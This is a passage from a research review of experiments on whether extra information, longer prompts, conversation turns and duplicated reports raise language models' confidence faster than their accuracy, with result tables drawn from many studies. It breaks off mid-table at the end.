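| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell from 64% to 62%. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 63% to 66% and didn't fall on any topic, while the other three models each lost 2 to 4 points. With 25 questions per topic, one question changes a model's accuracy on that topic by 4 points, so many of these differences may be luck.

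The confidence figures are less trustworthy than the accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. A model with that accuracy can score at most 0.34 if it gives at least 50% confidence to each of its answers. The researchers prompted the model for its confidence in its answer, but their scoring formula used the probability of "yes", so they may have scored some confident "no" answers as confident forecasts of "yes".

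Karkar and Chopra also read the models' explanations and named three ways in which news misled them, the first of which they call recency bias. On June 11, 2025, a model had to forecast whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, it gave a 34% chance. After reading that the index had just returned to 6,000 and that some strategists had raised their targets, it gave a 54% chance. The index didn't rise above 6,050. Over two days, shares are about as likely to fall as to rise, so the model should have given a rise of more than 0.8% a chance well below half.

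In the second, rumour anchoring, a model gives too much weight to speculation. A question from April 2025 asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model's forecast rose from 12% without news to 42% with it, and the tariffs didn't exceed 150%. Karkar and Chopra write that the model switched its answer to "yes", but in their log its answer is still "no". The higher forecast was partly reasonable, because the news snippets included reports that tariffs had already reached 145%.

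The third is definition drift, in which news changes how the model interprets the question. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model interpreted MATS as an academic programme and correctly answered "yes" with 58% confidence. When given news snippets, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show (also abbreviated MATS), it answered "no" with 65% confidence.

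The model's confidence in its chosen answer rose only in this third case. In the other two it fell, by 12 and 30 points, as the forecasts moved towards "yes". The damage in those two cases is more like the drift in Lu and Zhang's experiment than the growing confidence of Oskamp's judges.

### Why other forecasting experiments found a benefit

*Hindcast* (2026) found that news helped eight of nine models on past prediction-market questions. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. With news, Qwen3-32B's Brier score improved from 0.234 to 0.179, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 56% to 65%. Longer news histories helped little. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 63.4% between the shortest and longest histories, and its Brier score stayed near 0.21.

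Model size alone can't explain why Lu and Zhang found the opposite, since one of the models that benefited had only 8 billion parameters. That model was newer, however, and the mix of questions may matter more. A drift towards "yes" does the most harm when few events happen. If a model gave every question the same forecast and half of the events happened, raising the forecast from 33% to 49% would improve its Brier score from 0.279 to 0.250. The same increase made Qwen's score much worse because only 15% of the events happened.

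A search can also improve a forecast without the model weighing any evidence, because it may turn up the current betting odds. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with live web search. When the models could see the market's odds, all of them settled near the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. The researchers therefore hid the odds in their main tests. If an experiment leaves the odds in the search results, a model that only copies them may appear to have good judgment.

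### Diagnoses as a case unfolds

No published experiment appears to have repeated Oskamp's design on a language model, but several come close.

The closest study is *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026). Its 216 patients had bleeding around the brain from a burst blood vessel. After such bleeding, some patients develop a dangerous shortage of blood to the brain. GPT-5.5 Thinking estimated each patient's risk of this complication three times, using records from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5. It also stated its confidence in each estimate.

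Among the 201 patients with a clear outcome, the AUROC of the risk estimates rose from 0.703 to 0.747. But 16 patients had already shown signs of the complication by day 5, so their later records could reveal the outcome. Among the other 185, the AUROC hardly changed (0.706, 0.700 and 0.710).

Average confidence hardly changed either, staying between about 73% and 75%. The extra records therefore didn't improve the model's ranking of the patients, but unlike the extra information given to Oskamp's judges, they didn't raise confidence. The experiment differed from Oskamp's in two important ways, though. The model started a new conversation each time, so its earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. And it rated its confidence in a risk estimate, not the probability that an answer was right, so the difference between its confidence and its accuracy wouldn't be meaningful.

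The model's risk estimates matched the real risk well at the first stage but were modestly too high by the third. This is like the drift towards "yes" in the news experiment, and the cause may be similar if longer records contain more worrying results. The drift also had a benefit, as the model rated 7 of the 60 affected patients as low risk at the first stage but only 2 at the third.

Two intensive care specialists judged the same patients with AUROCs between 0.712 and 0.764, about as well as the model did. The flat results may therefore reflect how hard the complication is to predict more than a weakness of the model.

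### Confidence that rises with each test

In other staged experiments, the models choose what to find out. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025), six models questioned and examined a simulated patient, gave a list of provisional diagnoses, ordered tests and then gave a final list. They gave each diagnosis a confidence score. In the table, accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the list exactly matched a correct one, and confidence is the average score over the whole list.

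| Model | Accuracy, before and after tests | Confidence, before and after tests | Diagnoses on the list, before and after tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% / 35% | 45% / 77% | 3.8 / 3.0 |
| o4-mini | 15% / 32% | 38% / 78% | 3.2 / 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% / 23% | 33% / 59% | 3.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% / 23% | 49% / 70% | 2.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10% / 21% | 29% / 47% | 3.9 / 3.3 |
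| Grok 3 Mini | 10% / 16% | 30% / 36% | 4.3 / 4.1 |

The tests roughly doubled accuracy for most of the models, but confidence rose by more points than accuracy did for every model except Grok, where both rose by 6. For o4-mini, accuracy rose by 17 points and confidence by 40.

Part of the rise comes from averaging confidence over the list of diagnoses. A doctor who rules out three of four diagnoses should become more confident in the one that remains, which raises the average. The lists did get shorter, especially o4-mini's. But this can't explain the whole rise, because o4-mini's average confidence multiplied by the average length of its list was about 120% before the tests and 150% after them. The total can exceed 100% because a patient can have two conditions at once, but there is no clear reason for the models' totals to rise.

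Chiu and colleagues also separately examined the diagnoses that stayed on the list. Confidence in these rose by up to 12 points, whether or not they were correct, which they call a form of confirmation bias. Some of the rise may instead come from selection. Even an ideal doctor drops diagnoses that the tests count against, so those that remain will mostly have gained support, including some that are wrong.

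The results for medical scans were more worrying. In one experiment, *CardioLens* (2026) gave two open models one type of heart scan and let them request up to three other types before making a diagnosis. InternVL3.5-38B's average confidence rose from 81% to 88%, 96% and then 99% as it received more scans, but only 21% of its diagnoses were right. Gemma 4 31B's average confidence rose from 78% to 90%, and 40% of its diagnoses were right. Both models were as confident in their wrong diagnoses as in their right ones.

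Confidence rose with each scan, as in Oskamp's experiment, but these figures don't show whether accuracy stayed level. InternVL was right in 40% of the cases where it requested nothing and 13% of those where it requested three scans, but these were different patients, and the model may have requested more scans for the harder cases. The additional scans contained useful information, since the models' accuracy was 11 and 20 points higher when they received all four types of scan at the start than when they chose which to request.

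Models can also quickly become more willing to commit to a diagnosis. In *TCM-DiagCommit* (2026), a test based on traditional Chinese medicine, models received each case in three stages. Their average accuracy rose from 19% at the first stage to 27% at the third. They were ready to commit in between 1% and 14% of cases at the first stage, but in between 45% and 81% by the second. This is only indirect evidence about confidence, because a small rise in confidence can be enough to take a model past its threshold for committing.

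### How much the extra clinical information helps

Several studies reported accuracy at each stage but did not report confidence in a comparable way. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* presented 104 difficult cases in three stages, and every model's accuracy rose at each stage. Claude 3 Opus rose from 42% to 55% once it had basic laboratory results and images. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 rose roughly in a straight line as patient information accumulated.

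However, the first part of a case can contain most of the useful information. *CUPCase* (2025) revealed reports of uncommon cases a fifth at a time, and GPT-4o reached 87% of its full-text multiple-choice performance after the first fifth. Slovic's handicappers had also chosen their most useful variables first. A model whose confidence kept rising at a steady rate through the rest of such a case report would become overconfident.

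More information sometimes doesn't help. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compared the diagnoses models made from the first 24 hours of patients' records with those they made from the complete records. All four models did slightly worse with the complete records, with GPT-5.1 falling from 65% to 59%. None of the drops was statistically significant, but the models showed no sign of the improvement one would expect from days of additional observations.

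### Answering with too little information

If models' confidence follows the evidence, it should be low when important facts are missing. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tried to test this on five models with 500 multiple-choice medical questions. In the first part, they added notes warning that some clinical details might be missing. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed much. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and its confidence fell from 91% to 90%. GPT-5 stayed slightly underconfident throughout.

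A model that ignored the false warning was behaving sensibly, because the researchers had not removed any clinical details and the questions were as easy to answer as before. The researchers, however, interpret the steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty.

The second part replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, which was far too little, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 91% to 97%. These are serious errors, but the clinical facts were again all present. A model that could produce the missing answer might have treated "insufficient information" as no more correct than the other options.

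In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided 1,050 published clinical cases into single observations, about 26 per case, and revealed them to a model one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or make a final choice among ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had marked the point at which the observations first ruled out the nine wrong diagnoses.

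All nine open models tested often answered before this point. Qwen3-8B did so in 99% of cases and was right in only 11% of the cases it answered. Newer and larger models waited more often, but reasoning at length before each reply made them answer early more often again. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's share of early answers from 37% to 94% and cut its accuracy from 73% to 37%. ECE also rose in all seven models tested with reasoning. But some of the ECE figures are larger than overconfidence alone could produce at those levels of accuracy, so they can't be read as overconfidence gaps.

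The order of the observations also mattered. When Feng and colleagues rearranged the ones before the marked point, 29% to 53% of outcomes changed, depending on the model. Some changed because the model stopped at a different place and so saw different facts. But outcomes also differed when, in both orders, the model waited until the marked point and gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities.

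These models made their worst mistakes when they had the least information, whereas in Oskamp's experiment the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest at the end, when participants had the most information. Making the models wait until the marked point raised accuracy by 30 to 48 points on the cases they had originally answered too early.

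## Does a longer prompt or conversation raise confidence by itself?

News articles, search results and medical records contain information, so they can change a model's confidence for good reasons as well as bad ones. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to add text irrelevant to the answer, such as blank spaces, Shakespeare's plays or an empty exchange in a conversation.

Added length usually makes models less accurate. In the most direct test of how it affects confidence, it made one model only a few points more confident in the same reasoning. An empty turn in a conversation had no consistent effect, but a user's objections made small models much more overconfident.

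### Longer inputs and accuracy

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put all the information a model needed at the start of the prompt, filler in the middle, and the question at the end. They mainly tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

When researchers used filler to stretch 1,000 exam questions to 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by about 24%, even though it could still recite the needed information word for word for 970 of them. Trouble finding the information therefore doesn't seem to explain the drop. The filler might also have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced it with blank spaces, and then hid it from the models altogether. In that last version, the models could read the same words as in the short prompt, only farther apart.

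| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Larger closed models generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the word problems and 3 or fewer on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the word problems and lost 4 or fewer elsewhere. However, a Claude Sonnet model fell from 82% to 15% on the exam questions. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so most of this loss probably came from refusals or badly formatted answers.

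These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones, including GPT-5.1, also solved fewer tasks with longer contexts in *CL-bench* (2026), but those contexts contained more material to learn, which made the tasks harder.

Neither experiment measured confidence, so they can't show whether it fell along with accuracy.

### The same reasoning with and without extra text

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested newer models that reason at length before answering. The models attempted 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first with nothing before them and then after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labelled as old data.

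| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models reasoned less and got fewer problems right. When the researchers replaced the Shakespeare filler with mathematical lemmas and proofs, accuracy fell about as much in the two models they tested, so the filler's subject made little difference. Accuracy also fell, by 0.3 to 7.5 points, when an unrelated problem came earlier in the same conversation.

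The researchers then measured confidence while holding the reasoning constant. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written for competition problems from the MATH-500 set and cut off the last 64 tokens. They placed the rest after different contexts and had the model rate its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The table shows how often it chose "Almost certain".

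| Where the reasoning came from | No added text | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Problem after Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| Problem after earlier conversation | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Within each row, the reasoning is identical and only the text before it differs. The model's confidence rose with the amount of Shakespeare, and even 128 tokens had some effect. The same pattern appeared when the researchers kept only the first half of the reasoning, although the model was less confident throughout.

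Average confidence rose much less than these percentages might suggest. Qwen nearly always chose one of the top two categories, which stood for 80–90% and 90–100%. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, adding 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare raised average confidence from about 91% to 94% in the first row and from 89% to 94% in the second. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, Qwen usually chose 98 or 99. It chose 99 more often with the added text, but this can have raised the average by only about a tenth of a point.

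The experiment also doesn't show that the model became overconfident, since the researchers didn't compare its confidence with its accuracy. Olmo 3 7B, a much smaller model, solved 95% of the same problems, so Qwen probably solved at least as many. "Almost certain" may therefore have been the right choice for most of them, and the Shakespeare text may have made the model less underconfident.

Even so, the rise in confidence is a fault, because a page of *Coriolanus* can't make a solution more likely to be right. The same rise would be harmful on the olympiad problems, where added text lowered accuracy, but the researchers tested confidence on only one model and one set of fairly easy problems.

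Small differences in the length of ordinary exam questions don't seem to affect models' confidence. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a Greek-language exam benchmark, found almost no correlation between a question's length and the confidence of models such as Llama 3.1 70B. But those questions differ in length by far less than the length of a play, so the result may not apply to prompts with that much added text.

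### Added text suppresses self-checking

Shakespeare shortened the reasoning mostly by cutting the checks after the first answer. On the MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B normally reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens and then wrote another 2,624. With Shakespeare, it reached a candidate after 698 tokens and then wrote another 1,677.

To test whether the added text caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues again cut the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning, but this time they let the model continue.

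| In the next 64 tokens, the model | No added text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended its reasoning | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| Wrote "Wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Wrote "Alternatively" | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Wrote "But" | 46% | 38% | 20% |

In one case, the model worked out that 196 has nine divisors and, with no added text, checked the answer again. When 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem, it reached the same answer, wrote that it was confirmed, and stopped.

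Qwen seemed to treat the plays as separate from the task. It occasionally raised the possibility that a problem came from *Coriolanus*, then rejected the idea and continued with the mathematics.

Checking also helped less when the added text was still in the context. The researchers took olympiad solutions that Gemma 4 had written after reading Shakespeare's plays, 67.0% of which were right, and had it recheck them. Accuracy rose to 68.3% with the plays still in the context and to 71.8% without them. For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and to 69.3% without them.

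Higher confidence may have made the models stop checking, or the added text may have affected confidence and checking separately. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### An extra turn in a conversation

A conversation can also get longer without adding information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this with two guessing games, one about cities and one about things such as a television. The models received clues one at a time and guessed after each. The researchers compared the effect of a real clue with the effect of an exchange that added no information, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" answered with "Yes."

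The study tested a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, using five measures of confidence. Two of these come from token probabilities. One is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its guess is true or false. The other comes from asking the model whether the clues are sufficient to show that its guess is the only right answer. The table averages the changes over the four models and both games.

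| Measure of confidence | Change after an empty turn | Change after a real clue |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −1.0 | +2.5 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | −0.5 | +5.8 |
| Probability of "True" | +0.9 | +7.3 |
| Probability that the clues suffice | −7.3 | +8.1 |

On average, an extra turn didn't make the models more confident, but results varied so widely that a test of one model with one measure could have suggested either that it raises confidence or that it lowers it. In the city game, an empty turn raised the probability of "True" by 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Qwen2.5-72B. In the other game, an empty turn lowered it by 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

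The models also had little room to become more confident. In the city game, their stated confidence already averaged between 69% and 88% before the extra turn, but only 13% to 19% of their guesses over the whole game were right. One short exchange also adds very few tokens, so the experiment tests the effect of an extra turn better than the effect of length.

The researchers also gave the models all the clues so far in a single summary instead of a conversation. Accuracy changed by less than a point on average, but in the city game, stated confidence fell from 87% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 70B.

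### When the user objects

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small models factual questions from three datasets, then replied to their answers with random objections. Some objections were mild ("Are you certain about that?"), some were insulting, and some proposed a wrong answer. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) across the three datasets.

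| Model | Token confidence, before objection | Token confidence, after objection | Stated confidence, before objection | Stated confidence, after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 28% | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 36% | 33% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16% | 21% | 30% | 33% |

In a closer analysis of Llama, the increase was due to overconfidence. Llama switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, so its accuracy fell, but its token confidence didn't reliably fall with it. In about 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had just replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

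A second comparison shows that the conversation also affected confidence directly. The researchers removed the conversation and measured token confidence in the second-turn answers as if each had come straight after the original question. Llama's ECE was then 8%, versus 26% with the conversation included, apparently on the same trivia questions. The answers were the same in both measurements, so accuracy can't explain the difference. If nearly all of the 26% was overconfidence, the conversation raised Llama's average confidence by at least 18 points.

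The conversation made less difference for the other two models. Including it raised Qwen's ECE from 25% to 33% and Gemma's from 10% to 15%. For first-turn answers, the two measurements nearly matched in all three models, so the change came from the conversation. This fits what Kim and Kang found when they varied the text before an unchanged answer.

The researchers didn't include a neutral second turn, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the objection from the effect of continuing the conversation. The guessing games, which also used Llama 3.1 8B, offer a rough comparison. In those games, an empty turn changed the model's stated confidence by only about 2 points in either direction. The objections, and the changes of answer they provoked, therefore probably caused most of the harm.

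### More worked examples

People often lengthen a prompt by adding solved examples of the task. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal studied this in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), using tasks where a model chooses a label, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic or which tool a request calls for. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave the label it chose.

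Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, but calibration error was erratic on individual tasks. On one test of when to use a tool, calibration error rose while accuracy stayed about level. This is close to Oskamp's pattern if the extra error was overconfidence.

The average over many tasks was less worrying. Across Phi-4-mini, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-9B, ECE was 19.0% in prompts with 3 to 10 examples and 18.1% in prompts with 5 to 15. If these models were overconfident and their accuracy rose, their confidence must have risen almost as much, because ECE fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Fischhoff and Slovic's participants likewise gained less confidence than accuracy, on average, from solved examples.

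The choice of examples affected calibration more than adding a few did. When Dhar and colleagues used examples similar to the question instead of random ones, average ECE fell from 25.7% to 18.3% for Phi-4-mini and from 12.2% to 10.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this improvement may come from better accuracy.

### Listing the alternatives

Some added text narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked six models to answer 4,326 short factual questions and state their confidence, first without answer options and then with four, one of which was correct.

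| Model | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | ECE without options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |

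The options lowered ECE by a similar amount in every model, 41 to 45 points. GPT-4o ended up well calibrated, with almost no error left, because it had started with a smaller error. Chhikara concludes that the options improved calibration most in the larger models, which is true of the relative reduction in error but not of the absolute reduction.

Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy, which rose by 38 to 45 points because the prompt now contained the right answer. Assuming the models' errors were mostly overconfidence, their average confidence stayed about level or fell by up to 6 points. A calibrated model would have become much more confident, because the questions were now far easier. These models had been so overconfident before that roughly the same confidence now matched their accuracy better.

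The small drop in confidence may have come from showing the models rival answers. A proper test would use only wrong options, so that accuracy couldn't improve.

In Chhikara's tests, wrong options misled the smaller model more, measured by the share of right answers each model lost. Llama 3.1 8B lost 67 of about 240 (28%), whereas GPT-4o lost 137 of about 1,520 (9%). Chhikara reports that larger models are more easily distracted by wrong options, because a larger share of GPT-4o's changed results were for the worse, but GPT-4o had many more right answers to lose.

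### The model's own reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, it adds to its own context, often by thousands of tokens. Models write more about hard questions, so comparing long and short reasoning on different questions is weak evidence about the effect of the added text. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500, depending on the model. Long reasoning is therefore often a sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong, and a calibrated model should tend to be less confident after it.

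A better test varies the reasoning on the same questions. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as the reasoning progressed. Ordinary chat models also became better calibrated on two datasets when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. Qwen3, which can answer with or without long reasoning, was better calibrated with it.

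Length itself may not raise confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relationship across models between reasoning length and changes in confidence. The presence of words that express confidence explained those changes better.

Two papers report that more reasoning causes overconfidence, but neither is strong evidence. In the test by Lacombe and colleagues, larger reasoning budgets made Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly overestimate climate scientists' confidence, while its accuracy stopped improving or fell. Like their result on search, this is weak evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers.

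Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model can settle on a wrong answer early and then gather support for it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions. They report that its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 to 0.050 and then 0.015 as the reasoning budget grew from about 128 tokens to 2,048, which would be a clear improvement. But they also report that its confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. Both can't be true, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE. They also sent requests to a larger model, and fewer than half of all their requests produced a usable response.

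Long agent tasks add both reasoning and tool results to the context. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average stated confidence fell from 77% halfway through such tasks to 65% at the end, which was still about twice their 31% success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 46% to 34%. These values almost exactly match the gap between confidence and success rate at each point, so practically all of the error was overconfidence.

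## Why would confidence rise faster than accuracy?

Extra text raised confidence only slightly in the experiments that isolated length, so larger rises must come mostly from what the text contains or how the model weighs it. One possible cause is that the model treats copies of the same report as independent reports. Each copy would then make the model more confident without making its answer more likely to be right.

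### Three reports and three copies

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and a report names the right one 70% of the time. A reader with one such report should be 70% confident in its answer, and will be right 70% of the time.

Now suppose there are three such reports, whose errors are independent of one another.

| Reports that are right | Calculation | Probability | Majority |
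|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.7³ | 0.343 | Right |
| Two | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 | 0.441 | Right |
| One | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² | 0.189 | Wrong |
| None | 0.3³ | 0.027 | Wrong |

A reader who follows the majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4%.

How confident a reader should be depends on whether the three reports agree. All three agree with probability 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.370, and they are then right in 0.343 / 0.370 = 92.7% of cases. They split two to one with probability 0.630, and the majority is then right in 0.441 / 0.630 = 70% of cases, because two opposing reports cancel out and leave one. A calibrated reader's average confidence is therefore 0.370 × 92.7% + 0.630 × 70% = 78.4%, the same as the accuracy.

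If a report is right 70% of the time, three copies of it are also right 70% of the time, and they always agree. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports starts with odds of 7 to 3 from the first and multiplies them by 7/3 for each further copy. After three copies, the reader is 92.7% confident on every question, which is 22.7 points too high. Five copies raise confidence to 98.6% but leave accuracy at 70%, whereas five independent reports would raise accuracy to 83.7%.

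A reader who can't recognise copies can still allow for them. Three independent reports of this quality all agree only 37% of the time, so unanimity is a sign of copying. If half of all sets of three are copies, unanimous reports are right in (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.370) = 76.1% of cases. That is much closer to the accuracy of one report than to that of three independent reports that agree.

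Real reports often overlap without being exact copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula that Clemen and Winkler published in 1985 for normally distributed errors. If the errors in every pair of reports have correlation *ρ*, then *k* reports carry as much information as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, three reports are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and no number of reports can be equivalent to more than 3.3. A long list of search results may therefore justify little more confidence than the first few.

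### Do models count copies as confirmations?

Newspapers often reprint the same article. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies and found that 18.9% had one in another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection. Most of the genuine copies they examined were news-agency stories or articles shared among papers with the same owner.

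They then showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies from one outlet | Three copies with a one-source note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 0% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 62% | 82% |
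| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 61% | 0% |

Except in the fourth column, the copies came from different outlets. The last column added a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject every false claim but had no significant effect on the two small models. For Llama, the number of outlets mattered more than repetition, since three copies from one outlet persuaded it no more than a single report did.

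The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. There were equal numbers of each, so accuracy must have stayed near 50% however many copies the models were given. Acceptance isn't the same as stated confidence, but Metales and colleagues also ran a version in which the models could answer "Unsure". Phi-4 called 33% of the false claims true after one report and 96% after three copies, and answered "Unsure" to the rest. This is close to Oskamp's pattern.

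But the small models can't simply have been multiplying odds, because ten copies persuaded them less often than three. Some of Phi-4's answers to the longer prompts ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections, which may explain part of its drop. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) also found that repeating evidence had a less than proportional effect. The calculation with three copies therefore shows how large the error could become, but actual models may make a much smaller one.

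Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and asked for the probability that a statement was true. Each report had a 65% chance of being correct. They told the models in the prompt which reports shared a source and how strongly those reports depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted correlated reports almost correctly. When the correlation between reports from one source was 0.3, for example, three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, and both models gave them almost exactly that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, however, counted three exact copies as about 2.9 reports. On a question with even odds where both sources agree, that weight would imply about 97% confidence when only 77.5% is justified.

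Haiku also gave three truly independent reports a weight of 3.9, so double counting explains only part of its error. GPT-6 Luna instead gave the reports too little weight. Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning modes off, while the two accurate models reasoned briefly, which may explain the difference.

Some models are known to double-count evidence, but whether this causes much of the overconfidence seen with ordinary search results is still conjecture. Search results rarely include information about how much their errors overlap, so even a model that does the arithmetic for overlapping errors perfectly may not notice that it applies.

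A model's memory may also be one of the copies. Suppose a model learned an answer from an article during training, and a search then returns the same article. If the article is right 70% of the time and the model treats its memory and the search result as independent, its confidence will be 84.5%. Nobody has tested this case, but in related work on twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that wrong answers from an outside source lowered accuracy more when they matched errors the model already tended to make.

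### Do judges overestimate how well they use information?

Tsai and colleagues suggest a different explanation for their results with people. Judges have a limited ability to use extra information, and they don't allow for that limit when they rate their confidence. They may be right about how good the information is but overestimate how well they use it.

In the earlier example, five independent reports, each right 70% of the time, would let a perfect reader be right 83.7% of the time. An overloaded reader who relies on only one of them will be right 70% of the time. If that reader is still 83.7% confident, as all five reports could justify, its confidence will be almost 14 points too high, even though none of the reports copied another.

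Models do fail to use information available to them. Kawada and Kellis gave models proposed solutions to logic problems, some of which broke the rules. When asked to check the solutions, the models often recognised the wrong ones. But when asked to solve the problems themselves with those solutions provided, they adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had correctly rejected.

It is less clear whether confidence accounts for such failures. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and arithmetic problems with several kinds of evidence. The table shows stated confidence, then accuracy, for two of the three question sets.

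| Evidence | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5, arithmetic | GPT-4o, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
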